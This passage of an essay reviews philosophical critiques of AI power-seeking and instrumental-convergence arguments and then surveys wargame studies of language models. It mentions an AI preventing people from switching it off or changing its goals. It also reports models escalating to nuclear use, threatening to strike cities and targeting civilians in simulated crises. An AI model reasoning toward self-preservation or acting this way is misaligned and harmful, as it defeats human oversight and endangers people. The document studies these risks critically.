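Several philosophers think that the theory of instrumental convergence proves less than Bostrom supposed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, protect its desires and keep more options open. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly. The first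 bias still matters here, since leaving potential rivals alive leaves something to chance, though a tendency among agents with random desires is much weaker than default behaviour.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related criticism of theorems that seem to show that most goals lead to power-seeking. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems have serious problems and can't support the conclusion that AIs are likely to disempower humanity. A theorem about an idealized agent choosing among abstract options is weak evidence of how a trained system would behave.

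Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment* concentrates on how much power an agent would seek. Svarc grants that power is useful for almost any goal, but a father who needs some power to look after his children doesn't need to keep accumulating it. Predicting human extinction requires a much stronger claim, that destroying humanity if necessary is the best way to achieve a wide range of goals. Svarc also points out that states have long-term goals and come into conflict, and that this alone hardly shows they will destroy humanity. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point, but suggest that a state may spare its rivals partly because it gives at least a little weight to the welfare of foreigners. An indifferent AI would give human welfare no weight, so the comparison with states is reassuring only if AIs will resemble states in this respect.

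Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, an AI has less reason to fear people who want to change its goals, but it could still want to stop them from switching it off before it achieves its current ones. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument that such an AI would threaten humans needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the usual accounts don't support its conclusion.

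Some also doubt that anyone will build such an agent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes a system that pushes towards a goal from one that takes every available opportunity to achieve it. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might plan and forecast very well without ever considering taking over the world, because it didn't learn to do that kind of thing. Companies might also prefer such systems, much as employers tend to prefer workers who follow rules to those with startling ideas for making the company succeed. She adds that only long-term goals make drastic action worthwhile. Someone who cares only about winning their current chess game has no reason to spend time building an empire.

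These arguments weaken the claim that AIs will be ruthless maximizers, but they don't change how a ruthless maximizer would weigh the drawbacks of its options. Grace wrote before companies began selling AI agents that work on tasks for hours, so her doubts about demand for goal-directed systems are now less convincing than her point about long-term goals.

### Models that learn from people

Today's AI models are not indifferent in the sense the argument requires. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm. That writing includes moral philosophy and survivors' testimony, but also racist propaganda, military doctrine and decades of nuclear strategy. A model can therefore reproduce the reasoning of the strategic account and the ideas of the ideological one, depending on the situation.

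Grace finds this somewhat reassuring. Critics used to worry that leaving a single value, such as boredom, out of a list of human values would produce a terrible future. But an AI that learns to draw faces from examples doesn't leave out the nose, and one that learns values from examples may not leave out anything that important either. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) agrees that models trained on human text mostly show human-like goals. It warns, however, that newer models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which could pull them away from human ways of thinking, and that human-like goals don't guarantee safety, since humans are dangerous too.

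The more an AI resembles the people it learned from, the more we can learn about it from their history. Such an AI might have some of their sympathy, but it might also have their tendency to sort people into groups.

### Models in simulated conflicts

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the two accounts in machines. The researchers put 25 characters, all run by a language model, in a virtual town for three simulated days and divided them into two groups with no history between them. In some simulations, every character repeatedly received statements that the other group threatened their safety and resources (realistic threat). In others, the statements said that the other group threatened their values and traditions (symbolic threat). A third set combined the two threats, and in a fourth the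 statements denied both.

Realistic threat increased hostile acts about twice as strongly as symbolic threat (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). Symbolic threat had an effect only when there was no realistic threat, and only by making characters favour their own group. Friendly contact between the groups arose without prompting and reduced later hostility. These results support the strategic account, because hostility rose without any doctrine about the other group.

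The researchers did most of the grouping themselves, however, by telling each character to feel threatened by the whole opposing group. In the historical cases, the step that most needs explaining is how a threat seen in a few dangerous people came to be seen in everyone in their group. The experiment also shows only how a model imitates people, and hostile acts in a virtual town are much less severe than extermination.

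Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. When one side used or threatened nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

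In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always gave preventive reasons for acting, arguing that they had to move before the balance shifted. The argument for eliminating rivals follows the same logic. But the scenario included a statement that the opportunity might not come again, so the models were partly repeating their instructions.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It lost all four of its games without a deadline, usually because it held back, and won six of its eight games with one, using tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Even then, it said it was avoiding population centres. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident built into the game raised its choice to that level. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. In another game it threatened to launch its missiles at the enemy's cities unless the enemy stopped its operations,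 which was coercion because the enemy could still give in. Payne suggests that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that pressure could overcome this reluctance but not remove it, though he can't prove the cause from outside the company.

The models look much more cautious in another study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country they were advising, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, whereas the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 had crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of Payne's games.

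The difference probably comes from the format. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's models played against an opponent that kept escalating, in a game that someone would win. Human leaders also tend to do worse things in the third year of a war than they would have approved at the start, as happened with the blockade of Germany.

Jensen and colleagues also tested whether a greater threat makes a model more aggressive by adding sentences to some versions saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. These additions raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models. The choice of country mattered more. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This may reflect training data about those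 countries, including their actual policies, since a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers read closely mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The answers were also unstable, with all five runs giving the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall studied attacks on civilians more directly, with older models. In each of 90 simulations, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air war. The countries could choose from 30 actions, including strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp or a residential city. The average number of civilian targets chosen per simulation was 0.9 for Gemini-2.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for LLaMA-3.1. Depending on the model, 17% to 67% of simulations included at least one strike on a civilian target. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on civilian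 or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Those strikes would be war crimes, but they were rare. Six countries each chose three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices. Five of the 30 possible actions were strikes on civilian targets, so choosing at random would have produced about 42 such strikes. The models clearly avoided civilians, though not reliably. An agent that gave civilians no weight might have struck them more often, or might have ignored them as a waste of bombs. Drinkall recorded the reasons the models gave but analysed only their choices, so the study can't show whether the models struck hospitals to frighten an enemy, to punish one, or for no clear reason.
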